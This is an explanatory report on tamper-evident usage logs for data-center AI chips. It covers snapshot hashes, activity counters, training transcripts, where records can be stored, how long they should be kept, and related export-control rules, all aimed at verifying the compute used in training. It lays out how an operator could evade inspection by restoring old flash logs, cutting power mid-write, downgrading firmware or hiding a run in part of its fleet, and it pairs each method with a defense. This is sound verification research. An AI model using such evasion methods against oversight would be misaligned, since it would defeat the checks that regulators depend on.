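# Storing, keeping and inspecting the usage records of AI chips

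## What is an AI chip usage record, and what is it for?

An AI chip usage record is data that a data-center processor, or the server around it, stores about the work the processor has done. A sequence of these records forms a log. An inspector could use the log weeks or months later to check whether an operator's account of its machines was true, and in particular whether a given chip took part in a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model.

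Training runs matter here because lawmakers have tied legal duties to their size, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and requires risk assessments and incident reports for such models. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any system above $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A later order revoked it in January 2025. In both cases, the developer supplied the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, the US and the UK and found that none has an independent technical way to check such figures.

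Monitoring a site from outside reveals little about what its chips are being used for. A power meter can show that the site is running at full capacity, but climate simulations and financial models also run chips at full capacity. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that harmless and dangerous training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, and compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and how it is configured. Enrichment inspectors need access to the process itself, and a usage record would give chip inspectors something similar.

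Under a strict treaty, an operator might want usage records more than the inspector does, because they could help it keep its chips running. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

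### The chip, its memory and its keys

An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a data-center processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common example, performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision that Shavit uses for training estimates. An AI model consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. The list is too long for one chip, so engineers cut it into shards of millions or billions of values and give each chip one. The shard sits in high-bandwidth memory, the fast working memory beside the processor. Every training step changes the shard, so the memory always holds an up-to-date partial result of the run.

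A host server, an ordinary computer with its own processor and disks, controls each chip and can store whatever the chip sends it. The chip itself runs firmware, low-level software that sits beneath the operator's programs. If the chip's hardware supports it, firmware can interrupt those programs and read the memory they are using. Chipmakers can also design the hardware to reject firmware they have not signed. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

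A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the contents. An operator can therefore hand over a hash now and the file much later, and the inspector can confirm that the file did not change in between. A chip can also sign a message by combining it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who holds the matching public key can then confirm which chip produced the message. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its own identity and the firmware it is running.

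These tools depend on the key staying secret and the firmware staying intact, but the operator, who may want to cheat, has the chip for years. Hardware security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat both protections. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector could later find. The aim is therefore to make tampering visible, and Ansari also argues for this standard over absolute tamper-proofing.

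### Counters, snapshot hashes and transcripts

The simplest usage record is an activity counter, a running total of what the chip has done. H100s already contain counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for a log that an adversary might attack, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Even a secure counter would show only how much work a chip did, not what the work was for. Months of answering customers' questions could produce the same total as a chip's share of a training run.

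*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a counter tied to a particular model. A separate "guarantee processor" accompanies each AI chip and tracks how much computation went into each intermediate result. When a result moves to the next chip, a verifiable "receipt" is sent with it. An inspector could trace the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers from which training started, and add them up to get the total FLOP used to produce the model. The records have to be fairly detailed to avoid counting the same work twice. The receipts could also carry hashes of the training data.

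A weight snapshot is a copy of the shard of model weights in a chip's memory, taken at a random moment. The chip or a trusted server keeps only a hash of the copy, while the operator stores the copy itself. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a shard has far more than $2^{10^6}$ possible values, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. The hash therefore links the chip to one run without revealing the model. An inspector can learn almost nothing from the hash alone and cannot tell how many other chips were involved, how long the run had lasted or what data it used.

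That information is in the training transcript, which the operator writes. It contains the training data in the order of use, the settings (including the random seed) and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at intervals. The transcript is by far the most informative of these records. An inspector could use it to learn whether a text dataset contained code for cyberattacks, what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning, or how the finished model scores on a test of dangerous abilities. It is also the largest record, since each checkpoint may take terabytes, and it holds the operator's most valuable secrets. Because the operator writes it, an inspector has no reason to believe it until something outside the operator's control confirms it. The snapshot hash can provide that confirmation, so the two should be used together.

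### Shavit's design, step by step

Most of the questions this field now works on go back to Shavit's proposal, which combines snapshots, transcripts, a registry and inspections in one scheme. Shavit calls the operator the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", and assumes that the operator would gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant.

At every clock cycle, the chip's firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the work. When it does, the chip freezes briefly, sends a copy of its weights to the host server for the operator to store, and computes the hash of those weights. The chip then either stores the hash in permanent on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in fake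 weights just beforehand. They also have to be rare, because the chips in a training run work in step, and the others may have to wait while one is frozen. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

The operator must keep transcripts of small training runs as well as large ones, because a shard without a transcript could have come from either. At first it gives the inspector only the transcripts' hashes. To test a transcript, the two sides use a cluster of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. They pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They cannot expect an exact match, because hardware noise makes even honest repetitions differ. The inspector learns whether the transcript passes the test and whether the run obeyed the rules, without seeing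 the raw data.

The checking method is the weakest part of the scheme, by Shavit's own account. It adapts "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. An operator hiding a forbidden run is harder to catch than a thief claiming someone else's model, because the operator has the true transcript to work from and might spend more computing power on the forgery than on the run itself. Some forms of cheating are simple to prevent. An operator might claim that a snapshot shows only the random starting values, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Requiring every run to start from a known random-number generator and a short seed blocks both. The operator could also be required to log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which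 weights the firmware will capture. This works poorly for reinforcement learning that generates its data during training. Shavit's paper left finding a provably hard-to-fool method as an open problem.

The scheme also needs a registry of who owns each chip, or an operator could train on chips that nobody knows it has. Shavit thinks this is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometer level or finer in 2023. An international body could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to their owners, who would report resales and damage.

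Finally, the inspector draws a random sample of chips from the registry and examines them at the data center or a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose the whole run, and a large run involves many chips, so the inspector can check a sample instead of every chip.

Shavit acknowledges that the scheme would not cover every chip. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security hardware. Firmware also has no simple way to tell AI training from, say, climate modeling, so some chips would have to stay exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the inspector monitor. The exemptions seem the more serious gap, since an operator who planned to cheat would want exempt chips.

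Later work has tried to close the gap by making operators account for all chip use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which the operator registers all of its chips' activity and the inspector verifies the entries. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) develops a version in which system software issues certificates for workloads, each marked with the GPU-hours used. If the inspector knows how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously, the operator must disclose every certificate to account for the total. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop with hardware security researchers, discuss the components any such record would need, including secure meters, secure memory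 and counters that can only go up. They list tampering and privacy among the unsolved problems.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No law yet requires a tamper-resistant usage log on AI chips, and no chipmaker sells one. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to spread. If work started now, wide coverage would arrive between 2032 and the end of 2034.

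Operators and chipmakers do keep other records. Cloud companies log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari considers these records usable today, but each company sees only its own machines, and the records don't cover firms with private data centers. Chipmakers collect telemetry, measurements that machines regularly send to a remote server. Fleet Intelligence, a tool that NVIDIA says covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for export-control audits.

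Export control still relies on paperwork. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, uses licenses, reports and checks on customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whether a data center falls under the new license requirement depends on how much computing capacity it supplies to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of what chips can do. The rule mostly disregards what the chips were used for, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. To apply that exemption, somebody has to know what the chips were running, and a usage record would be one way to find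 out.

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to addressing AI chip usage records. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it is one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense act. The bill would mainly require proof of where a chip is. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, it would also order an assessment of tamper prevention and "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is doing, within a year of enactment, and the Commerce Secretary could then require further mechanisms.

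### An operator with 100,000 chips

The working case here is an operator with 100,000 H100-class chips and an inspector who draws a new random sample every 30 days. At Shavit's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second, a chip running without pause performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day. The fleet could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in one inspection round, 26 times the EU threshold.

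| Size of hidden run | Chips needed if the run lasts 30 days | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | about 3,900 | 3.9% |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | about 38,600 | 38.6% |

Real training wastes part of a chip's capacity, so an actual run would use more chips than this and be somewhat easier to find. Still, an operator could hide a run at the EU threshold in one twenty-fifth of its fleet while the other chips ran legitimate workloads. With one snapshot every ten days, the fleet would also generate about 300,000 hashes per round, each of which may need a supporting transcript.

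The regime's designers have to decide where to store those hashes, since a chip has little permanent memory, and how long the operator must keep them and the far larger files they refer to. They must also decide whether the chips upload their hashes as they work or hold them until an inspector arrives, who keeps the collected records, and who else can read them, which will matter a good deal to the operator. The inspector needs a sample size and a procedure for the visit. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, some of those sampled will be dead, unplugged or blank, so the rules must also specify what happens when a record that should exist is missing.

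## Where can the records be stored when a chip has little permanent memory?

An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, but this memory can't keep a log when the power is off. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. The operator's programs also write to this memory constantly, so it is a poor place to keep evidence about them. A log needs memory that keeps its contents without power, and the amount depends on the type of record.

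### From kilobytes to petabytes

SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. With one snapshot every ten days, a chip produces about 36.5 hashes a year, or 1.2 kB. Activity counters need more room because they are most useful if the chip records them often. A 64-byte record can hold a timestamp and a few totals, and one record a minute comes to 525,600 a year, or about 34 MB. The memory copies from which the hashes are computed are far larger, at 80 GB each, or 2.9 TB per chip per year.

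| Record | One chip, one year | 100,000 chips, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-byte hash every ten days | 1.2 kB | 117 MB |
| 64-byte counter record every minute | 34 MB | 3.4 TB |
| 80 GB memory copy every ten days | 2.9 TB | 292 PB |

The first figure is a little low because an inspector also needs a sequence number, a time and a signature with each hash. Shavit adds that training programs differ in where they keep the weights, so the chip may have to record which part of memory it copied. Entries of 256 bytes would probably hold all this and still take up only 9 kB a year. The last figure is an upper limit for this chip, since Shavit's firmware would copy only the weights, and training fills much of the memory with other working data.

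O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for about three years. Over that time, its hash entries would take up less than 30 kB, while its memory copies could take up nearly 9 TB.

### Fuses on the chip

Many chips contain fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn through once and nobody can restore. This permanence makes fuses well suited to storing evidence, but each one holds only one bit. A 32-byte hash would take 256 fuses, and a three-year log with one hash every ten days would take about 28,000. Some commercial flash chips have a write-once area of 4,096 bits, which would be full after 16 hashes, or 160 days.

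O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting events by burning a fuse for each one, which they note is practical only for rare events. Snapshots are rare enough that three years of them would use about 110 fuses, plus some spares because the snapshots come at random. An inspector would know from the count how many hashes to expect, which helps detect an operator who restores an old copy of the log, and the count would reveal nothing about the chip's work.

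### Flash memory on the board

Flash memory keeps its contents without power, and firmware can rewrite it. Nvidia's data-center GPUs already have some. The manual for Nvidia's command-line monitoring tool describes the InfoROM as a small, persistent store for the GPU's configuration and state. It holds settings, lifetime totals of memory errors, and "black box" data that includes cumulative running time. On chips from the Ampere generation onward, including the H100, administrators cannot use the tool to clear the lifetime error totals.

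The InfoROM would still be a poor place to store a usage log. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* describes how the driver writes memory-error counts and addresses into the InfoROM. The driver runs on the host server, which the operator controls. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes an interface for changing InfoROM settings without a firmware update. A usage log would need a region that only the chip's trusted firmware could write to. O'Gara and colleagues think that the permanent configuration memory in ordinary chips comes close to this, but that a log would need stricter security and more frequent rewriting.

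Records in the InfoROM can also go wrong in normal use. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* describes cases in which the memory fails a health check, the driver treats it as unreliable, and the stored error records may be affected. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a lifetime error total that appeared as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 ($2^{64}-1$), the largest number a 64-bit counter can show. The cause was a miscalculation, which a driver update fixed. An inspector might easily mistake either fault for tampering. It would help if the chip reported its own failed writes. There is a precedent in NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, which lists one error code for recording a memory repair in the InfoROM and another for failing to do so.

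Replay-protected flash looks more promising. Ordinary flash on a computer's main board holds its startup code but has little protection. Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)*, published in 2013, describes how someone with physical access can desolder the part and reprogram it, replace it, or record its signals and play them back later. To prevent this, the specification adds at least four counters that can only go up. The computer's manufacturer writes a secret key for each counter once, and the counter responds only to commands signed with a key derived from that secret. Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R* lists parts of this kind from 64 megabits to 1 gigabit, or about 8 to 128 MB, and includes AI servers among their uses.

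Even the smallest of these parts could hold a chip's hashes for far longer than the chip will last. A counter log with one record a minute would fill the smallest part in 91 days and the largest in about four years, or sooner depending on how much space the startup code takes.

Flash also wears out, and Intel's specification mentions a limit of 100,000 erasures. A log that adds entries in order, and erases a block only when it comes round to it again, will stay far below that. A running total that erased and rewrote the same spot every minute would reach the limit in 69 days. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the live total in fast, volatile memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, which would extend the 69 days to 11 years. On its own, this would let the operator cheat easily by cutting the power every 59 minutes, so that the saved total never rises. They therefore add a capacitor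 with enough charge for the chip to save the total as the power fails. They also mention a version without a capacitor, where the chip rounds the total up at every restart. If it rounds up by enough, a power cut can only make the chip look busier than it was.

If the AI chip fails, separate flash memory on its board may still be readable. The protected counter in that memory is harder to recover, because reading it requires a request signed with a key stored in both the flash memory and the AI chip. If no one else has a copy of the key, the counter can no longer be read. Someone else could keep a spare copy, but they could then also forge counter readings.

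### Disks, log servers and archives

Only disks have room for the memory copies. One 80 GB copy every ten days averages 8 GB per chip per day, so a server with eight chips would write 64 GB a day, which ordinary drives can handle. The fleet's 292 PB would fill about 9,700 drives of 30 TB, or roughly one drive for every ten chips. The drives would be a noticeable expense, but a small one compared with the price of 100,000 H100s.

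A host server's disk also keeps its contents when an AI chip dies, but the operator can alter or delete anything on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the server's owner should be unable to read or change. It does not solve this problem because it protects data in memory but not on disk (*Rollbaccine*, 2025).

The operator could collect records from all its servers on a central log server. This guards against the loss of any one machine and makes the records easier to find, but the operator controls the log server too. If each chip signs its entries, the operator can't alter them or invent new ones, but it can still delete them.

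Other equipment could write records to a log server without involving the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sensors outside the chips that log measurements such as power draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on a data center's outside connections and hashes the data that passes through. These records would survive if a chip failed, but they do not contain weight snapshots, so they could supplement a chip's own log but not replace it.

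A remote archive, run by the inspector or by someone both sides trust, is the only one of these places where the operator cannot delete a record. In Shavit's version, the chip stays frozen after each snapshot until the archive confirms that it has the hash. The archive needs little space, since even 256-byte entries from the whole fleet come to less than 1 GB a year. However, some data centers have no link to the outside world, so Shavit keeps on-chip storage as an option for them. A copy on the chip would also help if the operator sent chips to a neutral site for inspection, because Shavit would let the operator remove disks and other sensitive storage first.

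| Place | Capacity | Limit on writing | Who can alter or delete records | If the AI chip dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the chip | A count, or a few hashes | Once per fuse | Nobody can restore a burned fuse | Probably lost |
| Replay-protected flash | 8 to 128 MB | About 100,000 erasures per block | Firmware, or someone who removes the part | Often readable, but the counter may not be |
| Host server's disk | Terabytes | Not a problem at these rates | Operator | Unaffected |
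| Operator's log server | Petabytes | Not a problem at these rates | Operator | Unaffected |
| Remote archive | As large as its keeper wants | Depends on the connection | The archive's keeper | Unaffected |

### Separating the hash from the original

Memory that the operator can't easily alter is too small to hold the original records, and the operator controls the disks that are large enough. The usual solution is to store a hash of each record in protected memory or a trusted archive, and the original on the operator's disks. Shavit divides weight snapshots this way. Cankaya and colleagues do the same with network traffic, where the inspector receives the hashes and the operator stores the data for as long as the agreement requires.

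To check a snapshot, the inspector gets the file from the operator, has a machine that both sides trust compute its hash, and compares the result with the 32 bytes from the chip. If the operator had edited the file while it was stored on its own disks, the two would not match.

If the operator deletes the original file, the inspector can still use the hash to show that the chip took a snapshot at a certain time, but cannot recover what was in it. An 80 GB file contains 640 billion bits and its hash contains only 256, so nearly all the information is missing from the hash.

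Even an honest operator that loses a file cannot reproduce it exactly by repeating the training, because hardware noise changes the result, and a near match has a completely different hash. The operator will want backups of its snapshots, which raises the cost of storage. It must also keep anything needed to interpret them. In the network design, for example, the device sometimes hashes encrypted traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues have the operator store the encryption keys.

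The same division works for counter records. The chip could write its 34 MB a year to the host's disk and keep only a short summary in protected memory. A common choice of summary is the top hash of a Merkle tree. Software hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash is left. Any change to a record changes the top hash. An inspector can check a single record against the top hash using a short list of other hashes from the tree, without the rest of the log.

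*vCause* (2026) is a system for auditing computer logs stored in the cloud. Each computer sends a signed top hash and a few details with its logs, which take up about 108 bytes in total however many logs there are. On a dataset of real-world activity, the data needed for later checks added 7% to the storage used in the cloud. With a summary this small, even frequent counter records would need very little protected memory.

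### What should happen when the log is full

A few tens of kilobytes would hold all the hashes a chip records over its working life. But a log of minute-by-minute counters, or of every job the chip runs, will eventually fill up if the chip stores it locally.

The simplest option is to overwrite the oldest entries when the memory is full. NVIDIA's monitoring tool already does this with its optional list of the processes that have run on a GPU, and an administrator can also clear the list. If each job adds an entry, an operator could run thousands of tiny jobs until an incriminating entry was overwritten. Recording at a fixed rate prevents this. An 8 MB log with one record a minute covers 91 days, and the operator cannot shorten that period. The operator could still delay an inspection until the relevant records were overwritten, so the log has to cover a longer period than any plausible delay.

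Merging old minute-by-minute records into one 64-byte total a day cuts the space they need from 34 MB to 23 kB per year of records. But the inspector can no longer see how chip use varied during the day. A training run tends to keep chips busy at a steady rate, while customer demand rises and falls, and the two can produce the same daily total. An operator could therefore hide a training run by pausing its customers' work to make room for it.

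Hashes cannot be added up like counters, but the firmware can combine them by hashing each new one together with the previous result. The chip then needs to store only 32 bytes, and the operator keeps the full list on disk. To check the list, the inspector repeats the calculation from the beginning. If the operator has lost a single entry, even by accident, the calculation fails from that point on. The entries are small, so the operator could easily keep many copies to guard against this.

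Once the log is full, the firmware could also stop the chip until someone collects the records. No evidence would be lost, but anyone able to fill the log or delay its collection, such as a hacker, a customer renting the chips, or an inspector from a rival country, could shut down the operator's business. One stopped chip could also hold up the thousands of others in its training run. Stopping seems reasonable for hashes, because a log with plenty of spare room should never fill up, but overwriting at a fixed rate seems better for activity counters.

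### Restoring an old copy of the log

An operator can remove evidence without forging or editing any records by copying the contents of a chip's flash memory, using the chip in a hidden training run for 30 days, and then writing the old contents back. This erases the three or so hashes from the hidden run, and every remaining hash is genuine and has a valid signature. To hide a run at the EU threshold, the operator would have to do this to about 3,900 chips. That would take a lot of work if done with a soldering iron, but very little if software on the host could write to the flash.

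Computer scientists call this a rollback attack. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) gives a closely related example, in which a cloud company looks at a customer's sensitive data and then rolls back the audit system to hide that it did so. Encryption does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can restore old data without being able to read it.

The standard defense is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. The firmware raises the counter every time it adds a record and includes the new value in the record. If the latest record has number 12 and the counter is at 15, three records are missing. In Hartono and colleagues' system, a program compares the two numbers whenever it starts and does not run if the counter is higher.

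The counter must be stored where the operator can't return it to an earlier value when restoring an old log. In Intel's replay-protected flash, the counter can only be changed by a signed command that increases it. To read the counter, the controller sends a signed request containing a new tag, and the flash sends back a signed reply containing the same tag and the counter value. The operator can't pass off an old reply as a current one because it would contain the wrong tag.

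Counters wear out at very different speeds. Hartono and colleagues compared four kinds, and their limits give these lifetimes at one increase a minute:

| Counter | Increases before it wears out | Time per increase | Lifetime at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, built into some processors | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 2 years |
| TPM, a common security chip | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 ms | 7 months to 2.7 years |
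| Protected block in eMMC flash storage | 4.3 billion | about 20 ms | about 8,000 years |
| ROTE, a service run on four servers | No limit | 1–3 ms | No limit |

For a hash every ten days, any of these would be enough, as would a row of 110 fuses. Fuses are inside the chip, so nobody can desolder them. Frequent counter records are harder to store. To limit wear, Intel allows trusted applications on some of its platforms only 100 counter changes per day or restart. Firmware can stay within such limits by grouping records. If it raises the counter once every 15 minutes, it needs only 96 increases a day. Hartono and colleagues use the same technique and warn that an attacker can roll back the records in a group until the counter goes up. But an operator would gain little from erasing 15 minutes of a 30-day run.

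Sudden power cuts are a harder problem because the firmware raises the counter and saves the record in separate steps, and the power can fail between them. If the firmware raises the counter first, a failure before the save leaves a number with no record. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) warns that the system might then falsely accuse an honest server of a rollback attack. Saving the record first avoids that accusation but could let the operator delete a record undetected. Taking a snapshot freezes the chip, so the operator can notice it, cut the power before the counter goes up, and delete the new record without leaving a gap in the numbering.

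For snapshots, the firmware should raise the counter before it does anything the operator could notice. False alarms would be rare. Suppose that a snapshot takes two seconds and that each of the 100,000 chips suddenly loses power once per 30-day round. A chip takes about three snapshots per round, so it is vulnerable for six seconds out of 2.6 million. Across the fleet, that is about one false alarm every four rounds. With counter records every minute and a vulnerable period of 20 milliseconds each, the same calculation gives about 33 false alarms per round. This is another reason to group frequent records, or to fit a capacitor that lets the chip finish both steps after a power loss.

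Some researchers avoid special counters by keeping copies on several machines, so that if an attacker rolls back one machine, its copy no longer matches the others. Rollbaccine does this by copying disk writes to other machines. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes a method that needs neither a trusted counter nor storage that is safe from rollback. It works even if every machine rolls back at some point, provided this does not happen too often. But an operator that owns all the machines could roll them back together as often as it liked. For AI chips, this approach makes sense only if the inspector or a neutral party runs some of the machines, and the same is true of a counter service such as ROTE.

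Designers must also decide whether to keep the counter with the AI chip or with the server. Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) puts replay-protected counters in a small controller on the main board, which can have up to 256. That would be enough for every AI chip in a server to have its own. But if a technician moved a chip to another server, its counter would stay behind. The 2017 rollback paper notes that such a move needs a special procedure and the help of a trusted party. With 100,000 chips and regular repairs, it would be simpler to keep the counter on the AI chip or its own board.

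The operator could also roll back the firmware to an older version that did not keep logs, since the chip would accept any version the chipmaker had signed. Shavit therefore requires chips to reject older versions. An operator might also delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that the chip send a signed statement confirming the update well before any inspection.

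## How long should the records be kept?

A record should last as long as an inspector might need it as evidence. That depends on how long the training run took, how soon an inspector reaches the chips, and how long the operator can dispute the findings. In the worked example, the run takes 365 days, the inspector samples chips every 30 days, and a dispute can take up to 180 days.

### The minimum period

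Shavit wants the inspector to catch a run within a set number of days after it ends. With a new sample every 30 days, the last records of a run are at most 30 days old when the inspector reads them. They must then survive any dispute. To detect the run, the inspector therefore needs records to last at least

$$30 + 180 = 210 \text{ days.}$$

Detection depends on snapshots from late in the run. If the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP, a snapshot from the first $10^{25}$ FLOP could equally come from a legal run that stopped just afterward. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, where every snapshot from the second half is evidence of a violation. An inspector who wants to catch smaller violations can set the target at half the limit.

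To work out the run's total FLOP, the inspector also needs records from its first day. By the end of the dispute, these are

$$365 + 30 + 180 = 575 \text{ days old.}$$

Suppose the rules let operators delete records after 210 days. If an inspector arrives 30 days after the run ends, the remaining records cover only its last 180 days, or 49% of the work. A run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would look like one of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the limit.

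| Length of run | To detect it | To work out its total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 210 days | 300 days |
| 365 days | 210 days | 575 days |
| 730 days | 210 days | 940 days |

The longer period matters most for runs that the operator declares, because their legality depends on the total. If the operator hides a run, it can't provide an honest transcript to account for the snapshots, and the rules could treat that as a violation regardless of the total. The inspector would then need the total only to judge how serious the violation was.

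The regime's designers can set the length of the inspection round and the time allowed for disputes, but the operator decides how long to train. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 3,900 chips for 30 days, or about 320 for a year. An operator could train a model to just below the limit, store the weights until the records expire, and then resume. No fixed retention period would prevent this. A better rule would require the operator to keep the training transcript for any set of weights for as long as it trains further models from them. A signed running total of the compute used, attached to the weights, would serve the same purpose with much less data.

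Records must also be kept for much longer than the average gap between snapshots. If a chip takes snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, the chance that it has taken at least one in the last $t$ days is $1 - e^{-0.1t}$. This is 95% for 30 days but only 50% for seven. If chips kept their hashes for just a week, about half of the chips in a hidden run would have no hashes for an inspector to check.

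### Suspicions that arise late

Random inspections will miss some runs. In Shavit's examples, the target is a 90% chance of catching one. An inspector might learn of a missed run only much later, from a former employee or from the abilities of an undeclared model. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well and to help verify many kinds of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

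People often report a company only after they have left it. If a report arrives two years after the run ends, the records from the first day must last 365 + 730 + 180 = 1,275 days, or about three and a half years. If it arrives after five years, they must last about six and a half. An AI chip is in use for only about three years, so its records may have to be kept after it is retired.

An inspection can also go wrong without anyone noticing at the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. If inspectors discover a trick like this a year later, they will want the logs from before and after the visit.

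Suspicions about a run can arise long after it ends, which is a strong reason to keep records for years. But hashes alone are not enough, because even a whistleblower with a stolen checkpoint could not match it to a hash unless both came from exactly the same moment in the run. Investigating old runs therefore requires keeping at least some of the snapshots.

### A different period for each record

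The records differ so much in size that a single period for all of them would make little sense. These periods seem reasonable for the worked example:

| Record | Period | Storage for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | The chip's working life, then five years in an archive | Less than 1 GB per year |
| Activity counters | Five years | 17 TB |
| Snapshots | 210 to 575 days | 168 to 460 PB |
| Training transcripts | 210 days after the run ends | Depends on the number of runs |

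Hashes are so small that there is no reason to delete them during the chip's life. Five years of counter records from the whole fleet would fit on a single 30 TB drive, although the operator should keep more than one copy.

Keeping snapshots for 210 days is enough if the inspector compares each round's sample with the transcript during the run. Otherwise, the early snapshots must be kept for 575 days, because the inspector would need them to confirm the early part of the transcript.

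The table below shows the cost of hard drives to hold two copies of every snapshot, assuming a round price of $25 per terabyte. The last column assumes each chip cost $25,000, or $2.5 billion for the fleet.

| Snapshots kept for | Size of one copy | Drives for two copies | Share of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 168 PB | $8.4 million | 0.3% |
| 575 days | 460 PB | $23 million | 0.9% |
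| Five years | 1,460 PB | $73 million | 2.9% |

The servers, electricity and staff could easily double these figures. On the other hand, they use the upper limit of 80 GB per snapshot.

Transcripts probably cost less to store. If the operator always has ten large runs in progress and saves a 10 TB checkpoint from each one every day, it produces 36.5 PB a year. Drives for two copies would cost about $1.8 million. The training data adds to this, but the operator has to store that during training anyway.

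The operator could keep a random sample of old snapshots at far lower cost. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, however the operator spreads it out, and produces about 11,600 snapshots. If the operator keeps one snapshot in every hundred, about 116 from the run would remain. Five years of sampled snapshots for the whole fleet would take up 15 PB. The inspector must choose which snapshots to keep, and only after the hashes are out of the operator's reach. Otherwise the operator would throw away the incriminating ones.

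This works less well for transcripts, because an honest operator needs the matching part of a transcript to explain where a snapshot came from. The fleet takes about 10,000 snapshots a day, so keeping even one in a hundred leaves 100 a day, spread across all of the operator's runs. The operator would have to keep nearly every checkpoint to explain them all.

### What the law already requires

Existing record-keeping laws give some idea of what retention periods lawmakers consider reasonable. They cover sales documents, inventories, customers and the behavior of AI systems, but none requires a log from the chip itself.

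Part 762 of the US Export Administration Regulations requires companies to keep records of export transactions, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years. That period starts from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. These records can show who bought a chip, but not how it has been used. They need not show where the chip is now either, because the duty does not cover inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The November 2026 rule on remote access lists Part 762 among the parts it amends, so exporters should check the current text.

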